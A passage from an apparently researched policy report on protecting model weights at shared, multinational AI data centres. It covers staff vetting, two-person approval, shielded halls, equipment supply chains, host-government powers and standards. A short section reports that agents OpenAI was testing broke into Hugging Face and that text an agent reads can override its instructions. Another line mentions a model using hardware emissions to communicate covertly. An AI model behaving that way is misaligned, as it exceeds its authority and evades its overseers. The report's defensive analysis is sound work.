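The disclosure form imitates the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances, but the organisation may check the answers only against sources open to a private employer. It also rescreens people when they move to a higher level or when monitoring raises a concern. A team from security, legal and human resources can suspend someone's access if warning signs appear. According to the NIST catalogue on which the standard builds, human resources belongs on the team because some insider crimes follow long-running discontent or conflicts with colleagues. The catalogue also notes that using personnel records to look for these problems could raise significant privacy concerns.

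Ding's case is a rough test of the scheme. His thefts lasted about eleven months, so they could have fallen entirely between two checks, even at the 13-month interval for SenL-5. The duty to report foreign contacts and second jobs would have covered his dealings in China, but a dishonest employee will not report such dealings. The duty is still useful because an employer who discovers an undeclared second job can suspend access without first proving a theft.

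Thiergart and colleagues think their scheme is as close as a private company can get to a government clearance, but doubt it is enough. Government help could come through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have the same doubt about their two highest levels for protecting know-how, which could involve government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The doubt is reasonable because an OC5 operation can spend years giving a planted hire a consistent past, and a private employer cannot check that past against an intelligence service's files.

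### Two people for every sensitive step

Since vetting will miss some people, the standard also limits what anyone can do alone. Two authorised people must be present in the protected areas at all times. Everyone except SenL-5 staff, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the organisation logs what they do. Operations on protected weights need two approvals, at least one of them from a SenL-5 custodian. The organisation can enforce this by giving each approver only part of a cryptographic key.

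Requiring a second approval helps less when more people can give one. Suppose that ten custodians can approve a release of weights, and that each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of working for a spy. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6 percent, but the chance that at least two do is only 0.4 percent. With 30 custodians, the chance of at least two rises to 3.6 percent. A shared site that pools custodians from the operator and every tenant would therefore lose much of the benefit of a second approval.

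It is also doubtful that the two approvers are independent. A government that can pressure one of its citizens can probably pressure another, so two approvers within its reach provide little more protection than one. On a multinational cluster, the two approvers should therefore answer to different governments where possible. For weights that belong to a single tenant, this may mean involving someone from outside the company, who could then delay or block a release. The NIST catalogue also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and considering the risks of requiring two approvals when an emergency calls for an immediate response.

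A two-person rule requires many staff when each tenant wants its own people on site. Keeping a pair on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before holidays and illness. If five tenants each insisted on their own pair in a common hall, at least 42 people would need the highest level of access. A rule meant to reduce insider risk would greatly enlarge the group that could do the most damage. Separate halls avoid this because each tenant's staff need to enter only their own hall.

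### Why borders make vetting harder

Thiergart and colleagues list the screening of non-US citizens and of staff in foreign offices among their unanswered questions. Companies cannot easily rely on government clearances instead. According to RAND, a person can get a US clearance only if they need access to classified information for official duties and a US government agency sponsors them. Staff who guard a company's own model meet neither condition unless the company also does government work.

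Security clearances are also often not recognized abroad. Governments accept each other's vetting in some settings, such as NATO, where each member clears its own citizens to a common minimum standard. But these arrangements protect government secrets, while model weights usually belong to companies and are not classified. Norway, for example, has no general duty to accept a Singaporean or American finding that a technician at Glomfjord is trustworthy.

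Private checks depend on what each country allows an employer to see. European Union data protection law, which also applies in Norway, permits the processing of criminal records only under official control or where a specific law authorises it. Even the lowest level of the SL5 scheme uses criminal checks, which would therefore need a legal basis in each European host country. Staff monitoring raises similar problems in the United States, where Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow. If the suspected attacker is the applicant's own government, that government may also have issued the documents the employer checks.

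Excluding whole nationalities is often illegal, although the NIST catalogue mentions citizenship and nationality as possible criteria for screening outside developers. US law generally forbids employers from preferring citizens to permanent residents or refugees unless a law or government contract requires it, and EU law bars most employers from discriminating between citizens of different member states.

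A nationality ban is also imprecise. If five out of 10,000 engineers with a certain passport worked for their government, a ban would exclude 9,995 honest people to stop the five, and the government could recruit somebody else. A passport does not reliably identify the threat either. Gong was a citizen of both the United States and China, so a rule that admitted every American would have admitted him. On a cluster shared by companies from different countries, every engineer is a foreigner to at least one tenant, and a ban that reassures one company may bar another's entire staff.

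The Pentagon's 2025 rule avoids some of these problems because it excludes people by where they work, which is a better guide to who can give them orders. ProPublica cites experts who say Chinese citizens and companies can hardly refuse a direct request from the security services. A location rule is still imperfect, since governments can threaten relatives of people who live abroad.

### Who could do the vetting

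The question of who vets whom arises only when a site has several employers. The table extends the RAND and SL5 schemes to such sites.

| Who vets the staff | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator vets everyone to one standard | One set of rules and one place to ask | The tenants have to trust the operator's judgement, and the host country's law limits its checks |
| Each tenant vets the people who touch its machines | The tenant knows its own staff | The operator's administrators can still reach every tenant |
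| The host government vets everyone | Access to police and intelligence files | The host learns who works on what, and could approve its own agents |
| Home governments vet their own citizens and the others accept the result | The best records for most applicants | It works only where the governments trust each other |

An allied project could probably rely on home governments to vet staff, with an agreed minimum standard and a right to query individual results. Rivals would do better if each tenant vetted the staff who work in its own hall, and the operator vetted a small group for the common systems under rules that all the tenants had approved. Instead of handing over personal files, the operator could issue a certificate for each person with their sensitivity level, the date of their last check and the standard applied. This would give tenants most of the information they need and be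 easier to reconcile with privacy law.

Tenants may also want to veto individual administrators. A veto that required no reasons would invite discrimination, and a tenant could use it to remove a competitor's most capable contact at the operator. A better rule might let each tenant bar a named person from its own machines while that person continued to work for other tenants.

### AI agents as insiders

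AI agents do some of the work on modern clusters. Guo and Tomlinson call them "insiders" because they act autonomously. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an investigation that METR published the following month. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that malicious text in the material a model reads can override its original instructions, so an outsider may be able to turn a well-behaved agent against its owner.

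Interviews and reference checks don't apply to an AI agent, but an operator can control it in ways that no employee would accept. The operator can test the same model thousands of times before giving it access, grant permission for one task only, and record every action. Repeating the tests whenever the developer updates the model is the nearest equivalent to rescreening. An update may change the agent's behaviour far more than a person's behaviour changes in 13 months.

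The two-approval rule needs adapting too. Two agents that run on the same model should not count as two approvers, because an input that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Both approvers for a release of weights should probably be human.

AI agents can also bring a foreign supplier into the management layer. If Nscale used agents built on an American company's model to administer the servers at Glomfjord, its Chinese tenant could reasonably regard them as American insiders. Tenants should be able to find out which models the operator uses for administration, where those models run, and whether their developers can see what the agents read.

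### Allegations and overreaction

Overreacting to insider threats can drive away the people who develop sensitive technology, though too weak a response leaves that technology exposed. In *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang discuss allegations that a suspected Chinese intelligence operative targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia's board has announced an independent investigation and sees no reason to believe that company secrets were compromised, and China denies the allegations. Hannas and Chang argue that evidence of an attempted intelligence operation is not evidence of stolen technology. They add that spying, export-control evasion, conflicts of interest and personal misconduct can overlap but need different evidence and remedies,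 so a government that confuses them may act against the wrong problem.

The Ding case supports their distinction. After the verdict, an FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets on behalf of China's government, but the judge later found too little evidence that he had meant to help it. Ding did steal the secrets, and Google would have needed the same protection whether or not he meant to help that government.

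However, an operator cannot wait for a court verdict before acting on a suspected insider. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, and the jury reached its verdict almost two years later. Operators should therefore require much less proof to suspend someone's access than to punish them, and should make suspensions easy to reverse.

When monitoring flags someone, the response must be reversible, because most flagged staff are likely to be innocent. If two people in a staff of 1,000 are spies, and monitoring flags 80 percent of spies and 2 percent of honest employees, it will flag about 20 honest people and one or two spies. More than nine in ten of those flagged will then be innocent. If a flag ends careers, good engineers will avoid the site and colleagues will hesitate to report real concerns. A short, confidential suspension on full pay does much less harm.

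Accusations against an administrator are harder to handle when they come from a government, because its intelligence service may refuse to show its evidence to the operator and would certainly refuse to show it to a rival country's tenant. If the operator acted on every such warning, any interested government could remove staff at will, but ignoring them all would mean missing some genuine ones. The tenants could agree in advance that when a tenant's home government issues a warning, the administrator loses access to that tenant's systems for, say, 30 days. Any longer or wider exclusion would require a reviewer acceptable to all the tenants to see the evidence.

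## Buildings, supply chain and the power of the host state

Even if a tenant in a colocation building vets its own staff thoroughly, they may share corridors with technicians it knows nothing about. Some of those technicians may work for a rival from a hostile country.

### The company in the next rack

Shah and Feldman argued in September 2026 that a Chinese company does not need to hack an American AI developer if it can rent space in the same data centre. Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Feldman, a law student, has built AI tools for federal agencies. Colocation relies on neighbours being unable to get at each other's racks, they write, but short-term local contractors frequently replace servers. Someone who is often on the floor could get past the keycard doors and cameras and tamper with the equipment. They think this is easier overseas,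 away from American regulators.

The danger is plausible, but the article contains no case of one tenant stealing from another. Its opening example is a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency mine near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. US officials shut the mine down in 2024 because they were worried about the base, not about other tenants.

Rivals are also unlikely to have neighbouring racks during the largest training runs. At 72 accelerators to a rack, a run on 100,000 accelerators fills about 1,400 racks, so its owner takes whole halls or buildings. A finished model needs far less room. If each accelerator has 200 gigabytes of memory, one such rack holds about 14 terabytes, seven times the size of a trillion-weight model's weight file. Colocation is therefore riskiest for a developer that puts a few racks in a foreign city to serve local customers quickly. Space in such places is short. Shah and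 Feldman report that vacancies have been close to zero for three years, and that American firms are looking for room in the same Southeast Asian markets where Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are building.

Colocation companies agree that states target their buildings. Equinix, one of the largest, warned US government agencies about state-sponsored hackers in *Securing Critical Infrastructure for the Public Sector* (2025). Its example was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that breached several big telecoms companies. Those hackers broke in from outside, though, which is a different problem from another tenant with a valid pass to the building.

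Data-centre landlords have started to scrutinise their tenants more closely, mainly because of chip smuggling rather than the risk of tenants spying on each other. In November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singaporean company at the centre of an inquiry into smuggled Nvidia chips, and several related firms. *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that DayOne, a data-centre landlord, is ending its contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, which had rented 18 megawatts. Malaysia's investment agency is advising every operator in the country not to host the seven listed firms, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

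The same affair shows a weakness in Shah and Feldman's minimum remedy, that AI companies should know who their neighbours are. Tan cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of Alibaba. The landlord's list of tenants would have included Speedmatrix but not Alibaba, so a contract would have to cover who uses the machines as well as who rents the floor. Landlords usually owe their other customers confidentiality, so a workable clause might let a tenant name the companies and governments it will not share a hall with, and require the landlord to confirm that none of them is there and to give notice before that changes.

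American regulators are unlikely to require safeguards on the tenants' behalf. The Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that cloud providers verify who trains models on their servers, and a January 2025 rule would have required companies to store model weights on servers that hold no other company's data. Shah and Feldman describe both as effectively dead.

### Rooms modelled on intelligence facilities

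The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, would rule out placing a rival's machines in the next rack. Its building rules come from ICD 705, the directive that governs the rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Any machine with a network path to a protected model must be in a "Red Zone". Everything else belongs in a "Black Zone", which may be in the same building but has no connection to the protected network.

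The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier, soundproof enough that nobody outside can follow a conversation. There are no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden, and all equipment is wired. Any cable that carries traffic from a weight enclave out of the zone runs in hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. US rules for intelligence facilities require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

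Electronics give off faint radio signals and draw current that varies with their activity, so an intelligence service with good receivers can sometimes learn about the data inside them. The US government calls this problem and its countermeasures TEMPEST. Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding around the whole zone and dedicated equipment that smooths the power supply. Inside weight enclaves, they also require shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, partly because an advanced AI model might one day use its own hardware's emissions to communicate.

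Every 10 decibels of shielding cuts a signal's power tenfold, so 100 decibels leaves one ten-billionth of it. Because radio power falls with the square of the distance, a signal that a receiver could just detect a kilometre from an unshielded rack would, in theory, be detectable only within about a centimetre of a shielded one.

In a building with a single owner, shielded racks are a second line of defence behind the shielded walls, and Thiergart and colleagues present them mainly that way. If two tenants share a hall, the walls do not shield them from each other, so the racks provide nearly all the shielding between them. A shared site therefore needs shielded racks more than the single-company site the rules were written for.

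Guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material lies open in the room, or within fifteen if staff lock it in approved containers before they leave. A training cluster runs day and night and cannot be locked in a container, so the five-minute limit probably applies. At Glomfjord, a village in northern Norway, guards would therefore have to live at the site. They would be Norwegian police or a local company's employees, so their faster response would do little to protect a tenant that fears the host state.

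### What an existing site can add

Thiergart and colleagues focus on measures that take years to prepare, and say that shielding should be designed into a building as far as practicable. They do not sort their rules by how easily a shared site could adopt them later, so the table gives an estimate.

| Measure | In a hall with one tenant | In a hall with several |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocking doors, alarms, guards | The operator can add them within months | They let in every tenant's staff |
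| No wireless devices, cameras or microphones | Simple to order | Needs the consent of all tenants |
| Shielded racks | Possible at the next change of hardware, if cooling pipes and cables can pass through without breaking the shield | The same, and more important |
| Continuous walls, floor and ceiling | Possible as a room inside the hall, at a cost in floor space and cooling | Only if the tenant gets its own room |
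| Shielding and smoothed power for the whole zone | Means stripping walls and rewiring, so best built in | One tenant cannot do it alone |
| Alarmed cable routes | Feasible on a campus with one operator | Hard in ducts that the landlord lets to everybody |
| Fences, distance and guarded ground | Fixed when the owner chooses the site | Fixed when the owner chooses the site |

Adding measures to an ordinary data centre may also achieve less than the table implies. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) works through the design of a data centre meant to withstand a state, and concludes that a general-purpose site with extra controls has "limited upside". It gets further by removing capabilities and access. The resulting design tolerates delays, works intermittently, runs fixed software without networking, restricts what enters the building and keeps very few people inside.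 The source is a short set of slides with no measurements. It fits the RAND proposal for secure inference centres, but Comer works at RAND.

All of those choices conflict with why tenants share a cluster, which is so that many people can use the machines constantly, remotely and with whatever software they like. The SL5 Task Force allows six months for the switch to high security, which is too little time to put up a shielded building. An operator that wants to keep a high-security option open would therefore do better to build one hall to the stricter rules from the start and rent it to ordinary customers until somebody needs it.

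### Whose equipment

Most of the parts in the building come from countries that at least one tenant distrusts. These parts differ in what they can reach. Accelerators, main processors, service processors and network cards handle the weights or control the machines that do. Optical transceivers, the small modules that turn electrical signals into light at each end of a fibre, carry the gradients between servers, often unencrypted. Power and cooling equipment doesn't handle the model, but it can stop a run or damage the hardware. IAPS warns that an attacker could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation.

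American regulators have been widening their bans on Chinese equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of products that cannot get the approval most electronic devices need before sale in the United States. The list used to name companies, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that the FCC now adds whole categories of foreign-made products, naming no country but clearly targeting China. Models approved earlier stay on sale. In July 2026 the FCC voted to bar devices that contain key hardware from listed firms such as Huawei, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026).

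Chinese optical transceivers and power equipment are both hard to avoid. The FCC is drafting a ban on Chinese transceivers, but Chinese firms make two thirds of the world's supply, so the big American cloud companies may bear much of the cost, writes Stanciuc (2026) in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*. Customs records list 2,218 metric tons of transformers among the Chinese-made equipment that Elon Musk's company xAI bought, according to Popular Information's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*.

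Electrical transformers are a security concern mainly because they could be hard to replace after an attack, since they offer little opportunity to steal model weights. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that China would delay shipments of generators and transformers after an attack on American data centres, especially if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. No past crisis is available to test this forecast, but stocking spares is a cheap precaution.

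China has its own concerns about American hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips have any. Chinese officials can also cite documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which show the NSA opening shipments of American network equipment on their way to foreign customers. Cisco, whose equipment was in some of those shipments, later sent some orders to addresses with no visible link to the buyer. Beijing is also pressing its state companies to replace American technology under a programme known as "Delete America".

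The building itself can be suspect. According to a Le Monde report recounted by the Baker Institute (2025), the African Union's IT staff noticed odd activity in January 2017 on the servers at its headquarters in Addis Ababa, which Chinese firms had built. The newspaper's anonymous sources said that data had been going to Shanghai every night for five years. The African Union replaced the servers. China called the story absurd, and no government has published proof either way.

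Inspection offers limited protection against altered parts. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to examine critical parts by X-ray, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards, and to pass the same duties down to their suppliers' suppliers. If five of the 288 servers in a cluster the size of Glomfjord's arrived with altered parts, inspecting 20 at random would miss all five about 70 percent of the time. Inspectors would have to examine about 130 servers for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. These figures assume that inspectors would recognise an altered part, which is doubtful if a state made the alteration.

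If tenants come from rival countries, there might be no supplier that every government accepts. Each tenant could instead have a veto over the parts that touch its own weights, and buy those parts itself. For transceivers, encrypting the traffic matters more than the manufacturer's nationality, although encryption between servers still slows training. For power and cooling, tenants could require only spare parts on site and control systems that no outside company can reach over a network.

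### What governments can demand

The host government can send the operator an order instead of tampering with anything, and so can other governments with authority over the companies involved. The next table covers the five governments with an interest in Nscale's cluster at Glomfjord, where ByteDance is the tenant.

| Government | Law | What it permits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, the host | Criminal Procedure Act | Police may search premises, seize machines and order people who work with a computer system to give them access | A criminal investigation and normally a court's approval |
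| Norway | Intelligence Service Act, 2020 | The foreign intelligence service may have telecoms companies copy traffic that crosses the border | A court approves searches of what it stores |
| United Kingdom, the operator's home | Investigatory Powers Act, 2016 | Intelligence agencies may break into equipment and require telecoms operators, broadly defined, to help | A minister and an independent judge both approve the warrant |
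| United States, home of the chip maker | CLOUD Act, 2018 | Authorities may order a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over customers' data wherever it is stored | A warrant for content; the provider can object in court |
| United States | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Section 702 | Agencies may compel providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad | A court approves general procedures each year, but no individual targets |
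| China, home of the tenant's owner | National Intelligence Law, 2017 | Intelligence agencies may ask any organisation or citizen for help, and requisition buildings and communications equipment | Internal approval; no independent court |
| Singapore, home of the subsidiary | Criminal Procedure Code | Police may demand decryption keys | The public prosecutor's authorisation, for serious offences |

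Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails it kept in Dublin. The Act requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data wherever they store it. Nscale plans a large campus in West Virginia, which probably brings it under American jurisdiction and would let an American prosecutor with a warrant demand files it stores in Norway. But the prosecutor needs evidence of a crime, so the Act is of little use for plain espionage.

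Section 702 is the intelligence counterpart. In 2024 Congress extended it to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, so that it covered data-centre landlords as well as telephone and email companies. Congress set that version to expire after two years, so anyone relying on its exact terms should check what replaced it.

China's law alarms Western officials most because it requires cooperation in general terms and because a Chinese company has no independent court in which to challenge a demand. Chinese leaders reject this reading. Li Keqiang, then premier, said in 2019 that China had never asked its companies to spy abroad and never would. The law also requires respect for lawful rights. But outsiders cannot verify how the agencies apply the law, so anyone deciding whether to share a hall has to plan for it being applied broadly.

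The same states that compel access to data also try to stop foreign governments from getting it. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) describes digital firewalls meant to keep data from flowing out. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give foreign courts or police data stored in China without official approval. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data where that access conflicts with European law. Most model weights would count as non-personal data. An American cloud company with a site in Frankfurt could therefore be bound by both an American order to deliver a file and a European law against delivering it.

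Written law is a weaker guide to what the state might demand in Abu Dhabi, where the national security adviser also controls G42 and could make requests of the company without a statute or a warrant.

Tenant-held keys and protected hardware leave the operator with little to hand over, but they don't help against an order to stop.

### Closing, cutting off and seizing

In April 2009 the FBI removed the servers of Core IP Networks, a colocation company in Dallas, while investigating alleged telephone fraud by some of its customers. According to the company's owner, about 50 businesses lost service, most of them unconnected to the investigation. Police who cannot tell one tenant's machines from another's may well take them all, which is another reason for separate, clearly labeled racks and separate storage.

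Governments can also block or reverse sales. In 2021 Norway used its Security Act to block the sale of Bergen Engines, which supplied its navy, to a Russian-controlled company. The Act lets the government stop any activity that threatens national security, so in principle Norway could order Nscale to stop serving ByteDance. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment (CFIUS) can unwind the purchase of a data centre years after the sale if the parties never filed for approval, as ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* explains.

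A cut-off can also come from outside the host state. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned the company. Nayara went to court in Delhi and got its services back within about a week. An American company had applied European sanctions to a customer in India, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the refiner.

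A host state may gradually gain leverage over an industry that depends on its sites. Brookings compares this risk with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but notes that AI data centres are unlikely to become as concentrated.

The host state has real leverage, but it would lose a lot by using it. The Emirates want a 5-gigawatt campus, and if they seized the first gigawatt they would probably not get the other four. A seized cluster would also age quickly, because it needs spare parts, firmware updates and engineers from the companies whose property the state has taken, and the American government controls exports of the chips. A threat of seizure is most credible from a host that has already received everything it expects, or that faces a war.

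Tenants can prepare for losing a site by keeping a copy of the model and reserved capacity elsewhere. If a courier takes an encrypted checkpoint out of the country every week, the tenant loses at most a week of training in a sudden closure. Without reserved capacity, finding other machines would take longer than that because so little data center space is empty.

### Attack from the air

The clearest confirmed attack on commercial data centres came on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Middle East. According to Brookings, Amazon confirmed structural damage and power loss, and said that water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli attack in February, and struck American bases and civilian infrastructure across the region. Iranian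 state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

Whether or not that claim is true, it matters to anyone who shares a building. If an enemy regards one tenant as a military target, everyone at the site is exposed to the same strike, just as one valuable model attracts spies to a whole cluster. Cloud customers rarely know whether an army uses the same region.

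Brookings calls reinforced buildings, underground halls, jamming and air defence costly, and doubts that they would reliably stop long waves of cheap drones or protect the power supply outside the fence. The SL5 building rules don't solve this problem because they are designed to stop eavesdroppers and burglars. Brookings adds that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety. For a training run, keeping a copy in another country is probably worth more than reinforcing the building.

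Brookings does not think these dangers make foreign hosting unacceptable. Its August 2026 paper sets out the questions for a nine-month project and does not yet estimate how likely each danger is. It does distinguish training, which can happen almost anywhere, from answering queries, which works better near users. A developer that can find the electricity at home therefore has little technical reason to train in a country it does not trust. But if it runs its services abroad, it still sends the finished weights there.

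### The host's side

Brookings, RAND and Shah and Feldman all write from an American point of view and treat the host as a risk. From the host's side, a foreign company is using scarce land and electricity to run machines the host cannot inspect, under export rules made in Washington, and the arrangement can make the host a target for missiles. Heyes (2026), in *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale*, describes governments that now treat very large data centres as strategic assets and worry about securing their own access to advanced computing. A host that asks for a share of the capacity, or for a local partner, is often trying to ensure that nobody abroad can switch that capacity off.

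Malaysia shows how little freedom a host state can have. Of its 117 approved data centre projects, 55 are in operation, and Tan writes that the country is trying to shield the industry from Washington's crackdown. Its trade ministry said Malaysia would not "allow itself to be used as a channel to circumvent export controls", and a Malaysian agency is now advising the country's landlords on the basis of an American list.

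European governments have a similar complaint about American operators. In June 2025 a senior Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent, though he said this had never happened. Norway has begun with a more modest measure, which since 2025 has required companies that run data centres there to register with the communications authority so that the government knows who they are.

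China goes furthest in restricting foreign operators. According to Equinix's *Shanghai Data Centers*, Equinix runs four data centres in Shanghai through a partnership with a subsidiary of Datang Telecom, and the Chinese partner holds the licence. The United States behaves much like other hosts, though less consistently. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) finds no single American law on data centres, only a growing set of rules on investment, data, exports and suppliers. Shah and Feldman report that the Commerce Department drafted limits on Chinese equipment in American data centres and shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing. According to C4ADS (2026), China Telecom, which is under American sanctions, says it still operates data centres in the United States.

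Some host states have offered to give up part of their power to attract business. A 2018 Bahraini decree places data that foreign customers store in the country's data centres under the law of the customer's home state. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would allow similar "data embassies". The working model is Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, which has held copies of Estonian government records since the two countries signed a treaty in 2017. Luxembourg's officials may not enter it without Estonia's permission.

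A shared cluster could adapt the model of Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, with each tenant's hall protected by a treaty between its home state and the host. The host would keep control of the outer building, fire safety and the power supply, and would need some way to investigate serious crime inside the halls. Estonia's treaty, however, covers a state's own records and was made with a friendly fellow member of the European Union. A private company would first have to persuade its government to negotiate on its behalf, and a treaty between China and Norway to protect ByteDance's hall would be less likely than one between two EU members. A decree like Bahrain's is easier to get, but the host government can repeal it.

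## Who sets the requirements and who checks them

A treaty can keep a host government's police out of a tenant's hall, but it does not make the operator patch its software or clear its chips between customers. When a training cluster has tenants from several countries, it is not obvious who should set such requirements or who should check that the operator meets them. Nearly all the texts that describe good security in detail are voluntary. The rules that bind operators are mostly American export controls, which deal more with who uses the chips than with how well the site protects a model, and European laws for cloud companies of every kind.

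### Voluntary standards and binding laws

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-234, for supercomputers | Final since May 2026 | Voluntary for companies |
| NIST SP 800-239, for AI data centres | Draft of July 2026 | Nobody yet |
| SL5 Standard, version 0.1 | Draft by a non-profit group | Nobody |
| RAND's security levels | Research report | Nobody |
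| EU directive on network security (NIS2) | In force through national laws | Larger cloud and data-centre companies in the EU |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU |
| American export rules | Newest part in force since 19 November 2026 | Anyone who sells, ships or uses the chips they cover |

NIST published the draft by Guo and Tomlinson on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. Its supercomputer overlay took a year to go from public draft to final text, so a final version before mid-2027 would be quick. The draft could still acquire legal force. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), lawyers at Wiley Rein write that US government contractors have to apply NIST's general catalogue of controls, and that the new text may enter procurement rules in the same way.

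A procurement clause applies to a foreign site only if the companies in between pass it on. At Sines, Microsoft would have to pass the duty on to Nscale, and Nscale to the site's developer. The lawyers note that the draft calls security a shared responsibility of operators, tenants and model owners but gives operators more of the work. Most of the duties at Sines would therefore fall on Nscale, a British company that has no contract with the American government.

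The SL5 Standard has no legal force either. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's mission is to give "U.S. AI Labs" the option of reaching SL5. Developers elsewhere can follow the standard, but they could not count on the American government help it may require.

SL3 is closer to becoming a rule. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), suggests that a future law could set its basic controls roughly at SL3 and add goals at SL3 and SL4 for the riskiest models. The report also compares the 126 measures in RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and finds that several measures have no detailed standard, including outbound limits, monitoring of access to weights, and vetting of investors. An inspector can check two-factor authentication against a published text but would have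 to rely on personal judgement for an outbound limit.

European law binds more companies but is less specific. NIS2 obliges cloud and data-centre companies to manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and to report serious incidents. Authorities can fine the most important companies up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 does not distinguish between a cluster that trains a frontier model and one that hosts online shops.

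The EU AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty depends on where the developer sells the model, so an American company that trains in Abu Dhabi and sells in Paris must adequately protect its Abu Dhabi site. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Its signatories name the attackers they intend to stop, which must include criminals and insiders, roughly as in SL3, but must include states only if the developer expects them to attack.

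A dispute over provider ownership has slowed an EU-wide certificate for cloud services. France wanted to reserve the highest grade for providers that are not subject to foreign law, as it does with its own label, SecNumCloud. Other governments did not want to exclude American companies. The dispute does not affect EuroHPC's public supercomputers, because EuroHPC signs an agreement with the centre that hosts each machine, and its founding regulation determines which countries' users may apply for time. The centre largely decides how to keep those users apart.

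### What the gap analysis leaves out

An operator that followed every existing standard would still have security gaps. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) surveyed the most widely used standards, including NIST's catalogue, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and found that none was designed for AI training. They assume that a defender can inspect traffic as it enters or leaves, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators, where there is no inspection point. They also do not define weights and checkpoints as critical data or provide a common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft or sabotage of a training run. Few require adequate control of radio emissions outside classified sites.

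The proposed remedy is an overlay on NIST's high-impact controls, a stricter starting point than the moderate baseline of SP 800-234. Until it exists, operators should treat the management layer as their most sensitive network, protect checkpoint storage as they would a privileged system, and plan for AI-specific incidents.

The analysis assumes one tenant and one owner to keep the problem manageable, and warns that other kinds of ownership complicate it further. Under that assumption, the question of isolation between tenants doesn't arise. It is also obvious who should carry out each recommendation, which is not the case on a shared cluster. For example, a tenant can't harden a management network that belongs to the operator. Vetting firmware suppliers is also harder when two tenants' governments each distrust the other's suppliers.

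Sharing a cluster changes incident plans the most. According to the report, the cost of idle chips makes it harder to decide when to stop and contain an attack. A single owner can weigh that cost against the risk to its own model. If the operator of a shared cluster suspects that an intruder in one tenant's area may reach the management layer, shutting that layer down could stop every tenant's run, and most tenants would lose money to protect someone else's weights. At the $6 billion a year in lost value used earlier for the first Abu Dhabi gigawatt, a full stop costs about $16 million a day. The tenants should therefore agree in advance who may order a shutdown and how they will share the loss.

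### The American chip rules

Most AI chips are American designs, so the United States can set conditions for clusters abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is in charge of these rules, first restricted advanced AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Since 17 November 2023, companies headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, have needed a licence for these chips even if the companies are located elsewhere, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.

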